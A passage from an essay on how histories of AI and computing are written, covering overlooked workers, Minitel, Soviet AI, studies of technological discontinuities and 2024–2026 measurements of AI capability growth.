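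They are partly arguing about different achievements. Linnainmaa could have been first with the method even if Hinton and his colleagues did more to persuade people to use it in neural networks. Whether later researchers should have cited earlier ones is a separate question that depends on what they knew and when.

Some cases also depend on whether two methods are the same. A generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, trains two networks against each other. One makes imitations, such as fake photographs, and the other learns to tell them from real ones. Schmidhuber considers this a version of a system he described in 1990, in which one network earned rewards for producing results that another predicted badly. In their paper, Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished their method from related work by Schmidhuber, partly because competition alone trained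 their networks. Both designs set two networks against each other, so who gets credit depends on whether the invention is defined by that competition or as a way of imitating data.

Schmidhuber has a personal stake, since several of the achievements he wants people to recognise are his own. He also openly chooses events that look important in hindsight, which is how Butterfield said Whig history works. His dates are still useful for correcting claims about who came first, but they don't show influence, because later work can resemble earlier work that the later researchers had never heard of.

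### Ideas that come back

*History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (2026), by Luc Steels, Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp, describes threads of research that emerge, change, recombine and sometimes fade, not a single chain. VUB (2026), the Brussels university where they work, explains that Steels borrowed from evolutionary biology and that abandoned ideas can become relevant again decades later. The return of neural networks is one example.

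Search is a better example of recombination. Newell and Simon's theorem prover of 1956 treated reasoning as a tree of possible steps and used hand-written rules of thumb to cut off unpromising branches. DeepMind's Go program of 2016 also searched a tree, but used neural networks to estimate which moves were promising and who was likely to win. Decades of game-playing programs connect the two, so there is more technical continuity here than Haigh allows. Theorem proving has also returned. The exponent in OpenAI's matrix multiplication result has been formalised in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof by strict logical rules.

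This account fits almost any event, because an idea's disappearance and later return are both consistent with it. It therefore needs evidence that researchers had read or met the people who held the ideas before them. If they usually rediscovered old ideas independently, there would be no network for historians to trace. Steels and van Trijp also have an interest in the answer. Steels is an AI pioneer, and van Trijp studies how language changes, an approach that VUB contrasts with statistical language models. They warn that the current enthusiasm for generative AI is crowding out alternatives, including their own.

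The historian Lindquist (2026) argues in the essay *Weird A.I* that a feeling connects AI's past and present. In this account, the designers of early neural networks deliberately made room for intuition and emotion, and wanted machines that would seem uncanny. Standard histories miss this because they treat computing as calculation and control, much as the BJHS Themes introduction does. The idea fits chatbots, which people often talk to as if they had feelings. But Eliza produced the same reaction in the 1960s with simple written rules, and this shocked its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum. The uncanny effect therefore isn't specific to neural networks, and at least one designer did not seek it.

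The linguist Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further than Haigh in denying that AI is one thing. Bender argues that protein prediction, face matching and translation are done by separate, purpose-built systems, and that grouping them together makes it look as if a single flexible intelligence did them all. Many systems are still built for a single purpose, but general-purpose models have weakened the argument. One language model can now translate, write programs and hold a conversation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) had such models control a simulated robot, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

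Bender finds one lasting belief, which Iris van Rooij and colleagues call "makeism". It holds that people can rebuild thinking on a computer and that doing so would explain it. The Dartmouth proposal conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Feigenbaum made a similar assumption in 1963, and Altman seemed to share it in 2022 when he called himself a "stochastic parrot", a phrase Bender and colleagues had coined for language models. These quotations show that prominent people kept saying similar things, but not that most researchers believed them, and many engineers only wanted a program that worked.

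### Several histories of one machine

LeCun developed his digit-reading networks in the 1980s and 1990s with colleagues at Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone company. Harry Law's article in the BJHS Themes issue describes how the group chose its handwriting samples and test procedures carefully, which made its error rates look better. The group also used metaphors from the brain, such as "optimal brain damage" for a technique that removed weights the network could do without. Each of the histories above would emphasize a different feature of these networks.

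| What the history follows | Where it starts | What it would notice at Bell Labs |
|---|---|---|
| The name | 1955 | A gap, because people usually sold such work as pattern recognition or machine learning |
| Power | The 1500s | A company deciding which handwriting counted as a fair test |
| Technique | 1676 | Convolution and backpropagation |
| Ideas | No single date | Brain metaphors from the 1950s and 1960s in use again |

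All four entries can be true at once. Haigh warns in his slides against treating one strand of AI as the whole, and most of the conflict between these histories comes from that mistake. Katz makes it when he calls technical change a distraction, because a bank that wanted to read cheques needed a network that could recognise the digits.

The histories conflict more seriously when they explain the same event. Banks were using neural networks to read cheques by 1996. They may have bought the machines because the error rate had fallen far enough, or because managers wanted to employ fewer clerks and would have accepted less accurate ones. The banks' records could show which mattered more.

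## Who and what do the standard histories leave out?

Few histories of neural networks mention the clerks who read cheques before machines did. Historians have added many of these missing people to the history of computing, along with other countries, old machines and failed projects. Each addition makes the history fuller, and some also change where it seems to break or continue. Including workers and old machines usually makes a break look less sharp, while including another country can change the date of the break by years. Failed projects show that what looked like a single line of development was one of several.

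### The women who ran ENIAC

During the Second World War, nearly 200 women worked as human "computers" on the ENIAC project, calculating the paths of shells. Jennifer Light's *When Computers Were Women* points out the irony that six of them went on to program the machine that replaced them, which was also called a computer. It did their calculations thousands of times faster than they could with desk calculators.

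Haigh and Mark Priestley give a messier account in *Innovators Assemble* (Communications of the ACM, 2015). Because ENIAC had so little memory, a big job alternated between automatic and manual steps. The operators ran a deck of cards through ENIAC, sorted the results or punched new values on other machines, and fed the cards back in. Before this, they spent many hours plugging in cables and setting switches. Haigh told The Pennsylvania Gazette that the operators carried out steps "beyond what the computer itself could automate".

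As an invented example, suppose a set of trajectories takes 1,000 hours to compute with desk calculators. ENIAC does the arithmetic in one hour, but its operators need 30 hours to set it up and handle the cards. Although the arithmetic is 1,000 times faster, the whole job is only about 32 times faster. That is still a large gain, but nearly all the remaining time is skilled human work.

More than 50 women helped build ENIAC in 1944 alone, many as "wiremen" and "assemblers", and their names survive only in accounting and personnel records. The six women who operated it are now much better known. A review in SWE Magazine quotes a book that calls them "the first professional programmers of a modern computer". Haigh and Priestley object that the project hired them as operators and that they spent most of their time on the machine operating it. Programming became a separate job only in the mid-1950s,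 and Arthur Burks had drawn detailed plans for the trajectory problem by the end of 1943. But the operators did work out how to set up new problems, including loops and subroutines, so they did a good part of what programmers did later.

The history looks more continuous if the six women are called operators rather than the first programmers. Operators belong to a longer history that runs from punched-card rooms to the technicians in today's data centres, and the six women come in the middle of it, whereas calling them the first programmers makes them the start of something new. Haigh and Priestley suspect that people prefer to call them programmers partly because employers came to treat operating as low-paid shift work.

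In Britain, the status of the work changed along with the people who did it. Mar Hicks's *Programmed Inequality* (2017) describes how the civil service left much of its computer work to women while officials considered it routine. In the 1960s, officials tried to recruit young men instead, because they saw that computers could give their users influence over policy. Hicks argues that this wasted skilled staff and helped ruin the British computer industry. Competition from IBM would have hurt the industry anyway, so it is hard to say how much the policy contributed. In this case, including the workers in the history adds a break that no invention caused.

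### Labelled by hand

*An introduction to the history of AI* argues more generally that automated systems tend to redistribute human labour rather than replace it, and that AI depends on hidden work such as data labelling and content moderation. ImageNet's organisers, for example, paid people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to check what each photograph showed. The 2012 network learned to recognise images from the photographs these people had checked.

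People label the training images once, however often the network is used afterwards. If three people each spent ten seconds on each of the contest's 1.2 million training images, the labelling would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. If the trained network then sorted a billion new photographs, it would do work that would take one person nearly 2.8 million hours at the same speed.

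Redistribution therefore describes the start of such a system better than its later use. The general claim also fits poorly with the human computers of the 1940s, whose occupation disappeared. To test it properly, a historian would need to compare the hours of paid work behind each result before and after automation, including hours spent on repairs and checking mistakes.

### Old technologies in use

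Most timelines of technology record when people invented things. Edgerton (2008), in *The Shock of the Old*, objects that such timelines exaggerate breaks, because people keep using old technologies, often more than before. Steam power was more important in 1900 than in 1800, and Britain burned much more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s. In 2004 a B-52 bomber built in the 1950s carried NASA's experimental X-43A aircraft into the air for a test flight at about seven times the speed of sound.

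Edgerton adds that a technology usually reaches its greatest use decades after its invention, so a historian who dates its effects from the invention will put them too early. Economists once puzzled over why information technology was everywhere except in the productivity figures, and one answer was that people had expected the effect too soon.

Heavy use does not prove importance either. Edgerton wants historians to compare a technology with the best alternative. The economic historian Robert Fogel did this for American railways, comparing them with canals and wagons, and estimated that they had added less than 5% to American output in 1890. The economy was growing so fast that, without railways, it would have reached the same output in 1891 or 1892. For early computers, the alternatives included punched-card machines, people with desk calculators, and analogue computers, which represent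 numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. Anyone who says computers changed everything is implicitly making this comparison, which is difficult because nobody can observe the world without computers.

### Minitel after the Web

In the early 1980s, France's telephone administration began giving away Minitel terminals, small screens with keyboards that plugged into the telephone line. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*, by Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll, describes how a user dialled a local gateway and typed a code such as 3615 SNCF, for train tickets. The gateway then connected the terminal to the railway's computer over a public data network. The telephone administration added the charge to the user's phone bill, kept about a third and paid the rest to the service.

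The figures up to 1997 come from the OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998). The later figures come from *An Antique Land* (Thierry, 2018), a review of Mailland and Driscoll's book. The hours up to 1997 exclude calls to the electronic telephone directory.

| Year | Terminals (millions) | Hours of use (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 3.4 | 52 |
| 1989 | 5.1 | 70 |
| 1991 | 6.0 | 83 |
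| 1993 | 6.5 | 90 |
| 1995 | 6.4 | 84 |
| 1997 | 6.2 | 83 |
| 2005 | – | 20 |
| 2007 | – | About 10 |

The World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991, but the total time people spent on Minitel peaked in 1993. The number of calls kept rising and reached a new high in 1997, though the calls were shorter. In 1994, 1.2 million French households had bought something through Minitel, while 800,000 American households had bought something over the Internet. *Lessons learned from Minitel for the Internet* (1998) counts 14.5 million Minitel users in France in 1997 and about 1.1 million Internet users. The OECD puts the Minitel figure at 17 million. Minitel closed in 2012, after overlapping with the Web for about twenty years.

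Edgerton's approach doesn't guarantee a smooth history, because figures for use can also show breaks. France had 120,000 terminals in 1983 and more than five million six years later. Some of those free terminals probably went unused, but the hours of use were rising too.

### Turning points in France

The OECD's history of Minitel identifies a turning point in 1987–88 that no American event caused. Sex chat services had driven much of the early growth and took up nearly half of consumers' time on the network in 1987. The telecommunications minister called it immoral for public money to enrich their owners. The government brought in a code of conduct, and the telephone company started promoting services for business. Use of the numbers meant for professionals rose from less than 0.2 million hours in 1987 to over nine million in 1990. But the main consumer number lost only about 5% of its hours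 in 1988, so the turning point was more a change in policy than in what most users did.

Minitel had hidden workers as well. Chat companies paid people, often young men posing as women, to keep customers online for as long as possible. Software let each worker manage several conversations at once, and some companies later used bots.

Thierry says that histories written outside France have largely ignored networks like Minitel. Including Minitel makes the move to online life look more gradual, because millions of people were banking, shopping and flirting online before the Web existed. But it makes the technical history look less continuous, since Minitel used its own version of the data standards and eventually shut down. Mailland and Driscoll call the app-store model little more than a privatised version of Minitel's billing system. The resemblance is striking, but they don't show that Apple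 copied it.

The influence is easier to argue for inside France. *Technological national learning in France* attributes the country's late start on the Internet to its early lead in electronic commerce, whereas others blame France Télécom's monopoly. The two explanations are hard to separate because the monopoly ran the network that gave France its lead. Under either explanation, continuity in the older network delayed France's adoption of the Internet.

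### Soviet AI began during the American winter

In the early 1950s the Soviet press condemned cybernetics as "a modish pseudo-science". This changed quickly after Stalin's death, as the historian Slava Gerovitch describes in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). By 1961 the Communist Party's programme listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism. According to Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, the Academy of Sciences first gave "artificial intelligence" an official place in 1973.

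| Years | Usual account, centred on the United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–61 | The Dartmouth workshop and the first AI boom | Cybernetics returns to favour |
| 1973–75 | The Lighthill report and the start of the first winter | The first official AI bodies, and an international AI conference in Tbilisi |
| 1987–89 | The collapse of expert systems | A new AI council with high priority, then a national AI association |

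Both supposed winters therefore began while Soviet researchers were founding institutions. But the amount of Soviet research was small. Germogen Pospelov, who led the campaign for Soviet AI, estimated in 1986 that 250 people worked in the field, and the United States probably had several thousand. The Soviet case still shows that AI in other countries did not always rise and fall with American funding.

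The name and the technology also had separate histories. While cybernetics was in disgrace, Soviet engineers continued to build computers for the military. According to Nautilus, they avoided suspicious terms, since even "logical operations" might imply that machines could think. Later, Soviet AI meant mainly systems for controlling things too complicated to describe fully in mathematics, such as oil fields or the national economy. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, whose theory of learning from data became famous abroad, did not belong to the official AI bodies. The Academy classified work like theirs as "adaptive systems" and "bionics". A history of only what was called AI in Moscow would leave out the Soviet research that mattered most to later machine learning.

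Soviet planners also wanted a national computer network to run the economy. Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, describes numerous attempts between 1959 and 1989, all of which failed. Rivalry over money was partly to blame. When economists asked the Ministry of Defence to share its network, it replied that "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money".

Officials in Washington believed Soviet plans for a computer network were much further along than they were. In 1964 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, went to see Soviet automation for himself, and the only modern automated factory he could find was one that bottled champagne. In 1966 the CIA identified 350 Soviet computer centres that might become part of a network. A year later, the Moscow institute responsible for designing the system received its first computer and had to install it in a local school.

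Gerovitch notes that ARPA began to fund AI lavishly in 1963, during this alarm. If the alarm helped to release the money, an important event in American AI had a partly Soviet cause, much as fear of Japan helped to revive funding in the 1980s. But the evidence is mostly timing, and Herbert Simon, who sat on the panel that examined the CIA's warning for the White House, recalled that the panel dismissed it as a fairy story.

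### A chess program that never worked

Histories also leave out approaches that people tried and abandoned. For example, a short history of computer chess can go straight from the early programs, which searched through possible moves, to the program that beat the world champion in 1997. It would include Kaissa, a program from the Moscow Institute of Control Sciences that became computer chess champion in the 1970s.

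Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion and an electrical engineer, studied how a master thinks and described it as a three-level control system. From the 1960s he worked with mathematicians, and with government support, to turn this model into a chess program called Pioneer. It never became a competitive player, and he gave up only a few years before his death in 1995. Kirtchik reports that Botvinnik had meanwhile proposed using the same model to plan repairs at power stations, and later to plan the national economy.

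Soviet AI researchers thought Botvinnik's program, Pioneer, was closer to real AI than Kaissa, which they classed as operations research (the mathematics of planning and logistics) because it was not designed to think like a person. Including Pioneer in the history does not make the development of search programs any less continuous, but it makes their success over other approaches look less inevitable.

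Studying only the successes, which is called survivorship bias, can reverse a conclusion. Suppose 20 groups try to build chess programs, 16 by search and four by imitating human players. Three of the search programs succeed (19%), as does one of the imitations (25%), so imitation has the higher success rate. A historian who looks only at the four successes will see that three used search and may conclude that search was more likely to succeed.

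### What a history can leave out

A historian could reply that a history must be selective to explain anything. An account of every program written in 1970 would be too long to read and would not show why later ones worked. On this view, historians can reasonably choose events for their later influence, which is why Kaissa gets more space than Pioneer.

This test would also remove some well-known figures. Ada Lovelace, the Victorian mathematician who wrote about Babbage's planned engine, appears in popular histories as the first programmer. Yet Grace Hopper, who oversaw programming on Aiken's Harvard computer in the 1940s, said she did not know of Lovelace's work until 10 or 15 years later. Jean Bartik, one of ENIAC's six operators, has a better claim to inclusion because she worked with von Neumann in 1947 on planning a new instruction set for the machine.

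What counts as influential also depends on the question the historian is asking. A history of the Web's design can probably leave out Minitel, but a history of how people came to shop and bank from home needs to include it. Edgerton would have historians of invention cover what people were inventing at a given time, whether or not it succeeded. That much coverage is too much for a general history, but anyone who wants to know how often new ideas work needs something like it.

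Influence can also arrive late. A historian who applied the test in 1980 would have found little reason to include Rosenblatt's perceptron.

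## Do measurements show steady growth or jumps?

Historians often choose turning points by their later influence, which can take decades to appear. Another way to find a break is to measure something year by year, such as the speed of a message or the rating of a chess program, and check whether it ever rose far above its earlier trend.

Jumps worth a century of earlier progress have happened, but they are rare. Most progress has come from steady growth or a change in its pace, and AI has followed this pattern so far. Several measures of what AI can do sped up in 2024, but none jumped by anything like ten years' worth of progress. Steady growth can still have sudden results when it crosses a threshold. In 2026, AI helped resolve more of the best-known open problems in mathematics in six months than mathematicians had in the previous 34 years.

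### Years of progress at once

The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that came in a single event. It equals the difference between the new value and the value expected from the old trend, divided by the old yearly gain.

Suppose a measure stands at 100 and its trend points to 102 next year, but it reaches 150 instead. If the trend is a straight line, the measure gains two points a year, so the extra 48 points equal 24 years of progress at the old rate. If the trend is growth of 2% a year, the yearly gains get larger over time, so the jump equals about 19.5 years of progress, which is log(150/102) divided by log(1.02).

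A slow trend makes any jump look bigger. If the measure had been rising by only 0.1 a year, the same jump to 150 would have put it 499 years ahead of the trend.

The choice of curve can matter even more. The SS Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of the trend in warship size if that trend is assumed to rise by a constant amount or a constant percentage each year. But warships had been growing faster and faster, and on a curve that allows for this, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

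### A search through the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) used this definition to study how common jumps are. The researchers started with inventions that sounded abrupt, such as the cotton gin, and took further suggestions from the public. For each one, they looked for a measure with usable data, worked out the earlier rate of progress, and recorded every jump equal to more than ten years of progress at that rate. They called a jump "robust" if they judged it a clear departure from the past trend.

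Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events that caused robust jumps of more than a century.

| Event | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
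| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
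| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The first Atlantic cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. At that rate, a message of 140 characters, or about 25 words, would take roughly four hours. Ships had been getting faster so slowly that this jump equaled 2,085 years of progress at their previous rate. That figure describes the size of the jump and is not a forecast of when ships would have matched the cable.

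The jump was also limited to short messages, since one of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after about a month, and the next working one came eight years later. AI Impacts also examined a broader measure, the amount of information a link can carry multiplied by the distance it covers, and found no jump equal to even ten years of progress between 1840 and 2015. The year 1858 is therefore a turning point for short, urgent messages but not for telecommunications capacity.

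Some of the ten events came from one buyer or builder pushing a single feature to an extreme. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but its shells were small and it could hit only a target the size of a city. The steamship Great Eastern ran at a loss for years. Of the 88 jumps of ten years or more that AI Impacts recorded, 73 were in measures of a product's features, such as height or size.

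The 1919 jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings had a different cause. The first aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed that record-breaking ocean liners reached six years later. Planes then got faster every year, but the record for crossing the Atlantic didn't reflect this until one could fly the whole distance. The winning plane was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record rose all at once after 16 years of gradual improvement in planes. Grace points out that someone following the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the missile jump of 1957 in the same way.

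### How common are jumps?

The investigation's totals can look inconsistent because they count different things. A single event can cause jumps in several measures. The 1919 flight, for example, raised the records for carrying passengers and for carrying weapons.

| | All jumps over 10 years | Over 100 years | Robust | Robust and over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
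| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Grace finds large robust jumps in ten of the 63 events and smaller robust jumps in five. The other 48 are in trends too unclear to judge. She counts 37 trends and the main page counts 38, but the difference hardly affects the percentages.

Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 12 had a robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound on the chance of a jump in a typical technology, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have one. Even in these trends, large robust jumps accounted for only 14% of total progress on average.

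To avoid this selection bias, a forecaster later took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of the history of technology and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Of the 19, 12 seemed big, or 24% of the list. The forecaster guessed that about a third of those 12, or 8% of the list, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. This sample is less biased, but the judgements are less rigorous because they rest mainly on reading encyclopedia articles. Wikipedia's editors may also be more likely to list a technology that arrived dramatically.

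Many of the jumps marked the start of faster growth. The record temperature for superconductors went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7. After the printing press, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. Faster growth like this can matter more in the long run than the jump itself.

Two of the cases come from AI. The 2012 ImageNet result changed computer vision, but the jump was less than ten years' worth of progress, and the comparison covers only two earlier years of the contest. The ratings of the best chess programs on one long-running list never jumped by ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018, although computers went from losing to the world champion to beating him in that period.

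### Computing power and better methods

Progress in AI depends partly on how much computing companies can afford. In *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, Sevilla and Roldán (2024) estimated that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that the AI chip computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

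Better methods also let companies get more from the same chips. Researchers measure this algorithmic efficiency by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. At a steady rate, the computation needed would have halved about every nine months.

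They then removed important innovations from small models one at a time to find out which had produced the gain. Together these accounted for less than a tenfold improvement. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another tenfold, for a total of under 100-fold. Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. Including this effect brought the total they could explain to 6,930-fold.

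One invention can therefore look like years of steady progress. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one for a small model, four times as efficient for a model that uses ten times the computation, and eight times as efficient for one that uses 100 times. A company that increases its computation tenfold every year will see the new design's advantage over the old one double every year, without inventing anything else. Gundlach and colleagues make a strong case that a few innovations produced most of the gain, at least for large models. For small models, progress has been much slower than the 22,000-fold figure suggests.

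AI prices reflect the combined effects of chips, methods and competition. In an earlier issue of the same newsletter, Stewart (2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

### Did AI speed up in 2024?

Measuring what models can do is harder, because a test that is difficult one year may be too easy the next. Epoch AI, the research group behind that newsletter, therefore combines nearly 40 tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, which comes from exam design, assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and predicts the model's score from the gap between them. On a typical test, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, one that is one unit better scores 73%, and one that is two units better scores 88%. The formula thus treats rises from 50% to 73% and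 from 73% to 88% as equal gains in ability.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so the difference in scores doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

The best score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI, which warns that its data from before 2023 are very uncertain. In a separate Epoch AI comparison, the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by six. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated change of pace, so either the estimate is slightly too early or something else contributed.

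METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times people on a range of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. In 2025 METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Epoch AI finds that the length began growing 40% faster in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

A curve that bends can nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so a better fit is weak evidence that the trend has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a stricter test. The researchers used eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a specific date. They fitted each curve to early results, compared its predictions with the next six months of results, then added one more result to the early data and repeated the process.

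Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up: the ECI, METR's task length and an index of mathematics tests. Across these three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. However, several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well, so it is unclear from these data whether AI progress moved once to a faster pace or is still accelerating.

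The fourth measure, an index based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and its results cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The three measures that showed a speed-up focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can easily train models by trial and error. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

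All these measures also depend on tests that people design with current models in mind. If test designers changed their habits in 2024, several measures could have sped up together for that reason.

Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, accepts that AI progress sped up but suggests the speed-up may be temporary, because companies were expanding expensive new training methods from a small base. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on a new method can increase that spending tenfold twice, but after that the spending can grow only as fast as the whole budget. Popst also notes that the speed-up came at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers much, so those tools are unlikely to have caused it.

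The results since then do not suggest a slowdown. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the trend for reasoning models, though they call it "just one data point". Growth of 14 points a year would have taken the record from about 162.5 in June to about 168 in November, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead of that pace.

AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, and by that standard five months is tiny. A ten-year jump in the ECI would require a model 140 points above the trend, nearly three times the gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5.2. When a field already moves this fast, even an extraordinary year counts as continuous by this measure.

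### Thirty-two problems in six months

The clearest jump in recent AI is in mathematics. Of the 100 open problems that papers mention most, djbinder counted 32 resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. No earlier year had more than four. At the old average of less than one a year, 32 resolutions would have taken at least 34 years. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous of these problems, on 20 November 2026.

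*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, an older study by AI Impacts, gives a similar comparison. It used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and estimated that half of them would be resolved after about 100 years. At that rate, resolving 32 out of 100 would take about 56 years. The match is only approximate because the two lists are different and both favour problems that became famous.

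*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model, so the model made progress on about 9%. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Only 78 were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many possibilities. The model used about three hours of computing per result, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000, while a mathematician could easily spend years on one such problem.

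Google DeepMind's own measure of AI capability rose at a steady rate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists as a main finding that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Decrypt (October 2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

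An index can rise steadily while solutions arrive in a sudden wave. In an invented example, a proof needs 100 steps, one mistake ruins it, and a model's chance of getting each step right rises by one percentage point a year. The chance of a complete proof is that probability raised to the 100th power.

| Year | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of a complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0.2% |
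| 2 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 96% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 97% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 98% | 13.3% |
| 6 | 99% | 36.6% |

The model improves at single steps by the same small amount every year, but when given 100 open problems, it solves almost none for three years, then five, 13 and 37. Most of the improvement happens before it shows up in the number of solved problems, just as aeroplanes improved before any could cross the Atlantic.

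This probably explains part of the jump in mathematics, but not necessarily all of it. Google's index measures Google's own models, while much of the mathematics came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose strongest models may have improved faster. People also began trying models on far more problems, which alone would produce more solutions. Running models from 2024 and 2025 on the same problems with the same amount of computing would help separate these causes. If their success rates rose gradually from very low levels, the threshold explanation would look much stronger.

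### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Google's report measures the pace of the whole research process, which can stay steady while one part of it changes sharply. If programming takes 30% of a research project's time and AI makes programming ten times faster, the project takes 73% of its former time, so it is only about 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic's figure for the share of code written by Claude, more than 90%, is therefore weak evidence of how fast the company's research is moving.

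However, a steady trend does not prove that AI is contributing little, because its help may be offsetting harder research or slower growth in computing power. In November 2026, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported that month in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. His statement is hard to reconcile with the October report's emphasis but does not strictly contradict it. To test his claim, the company would have to compare similar projects with and without AI help.

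### Choosing what to measure

Even careful measurements of growth can differ depending on what they measure. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li compares two measures of growth in the world's AI chips. Their raw computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, but their capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6, because newer chips are better at that work than their raw speed suggests. Both figures are correct, but the larger one is more useful for estimating how many agents the world could run.

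Choosing between a capability index and a count of solved problems is harder, because the two reflect different ideas of what matters. The index rises with every small gain on a test, while the count rises only when a problem is solved, and by the same amount for the Riemann hypothesis as for any other problem on the list. More data would make both measures more precise but would not show which one a historian should use to date a break in AI.

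The answer also depends on whose experience the history describes. Some critics of the search for discontinuities object that almost anything looks continuous with enough hindsight and the right variable. Western warships had been growing for centuries before American steamships reached Japan in 1853, and their size can be plotted as a smooth curve. But the change would have looked sudden to people watching from the Japanese shore, who had not seen the earlier ships.

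## How do these histories shape expectations about the pace of AI?

Forecasters who see the history of computing as a smooth curve will probably extend it, while those who see booms and slumps will expect another slump. Others compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change factories, or with the human species, which changed the world in ways no other ape had.

By December 2026, forecasts that extended recent trends had predicted the technology fairly well, although their dates were often off by some years. Predictions of a new AI winter had so far not come true. Companies had adopted AI quickly for programming and slowly for medicine. There is very little evidence, however, that reading one history rather than another changes anyone's forecast.

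### Kurzweil's five technologies

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case for smooth acceleration in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which plotted how many calculations a second $1,000 would buy on 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as it neared its limits and another took over. The time it took for calculations per dollar to double fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001.

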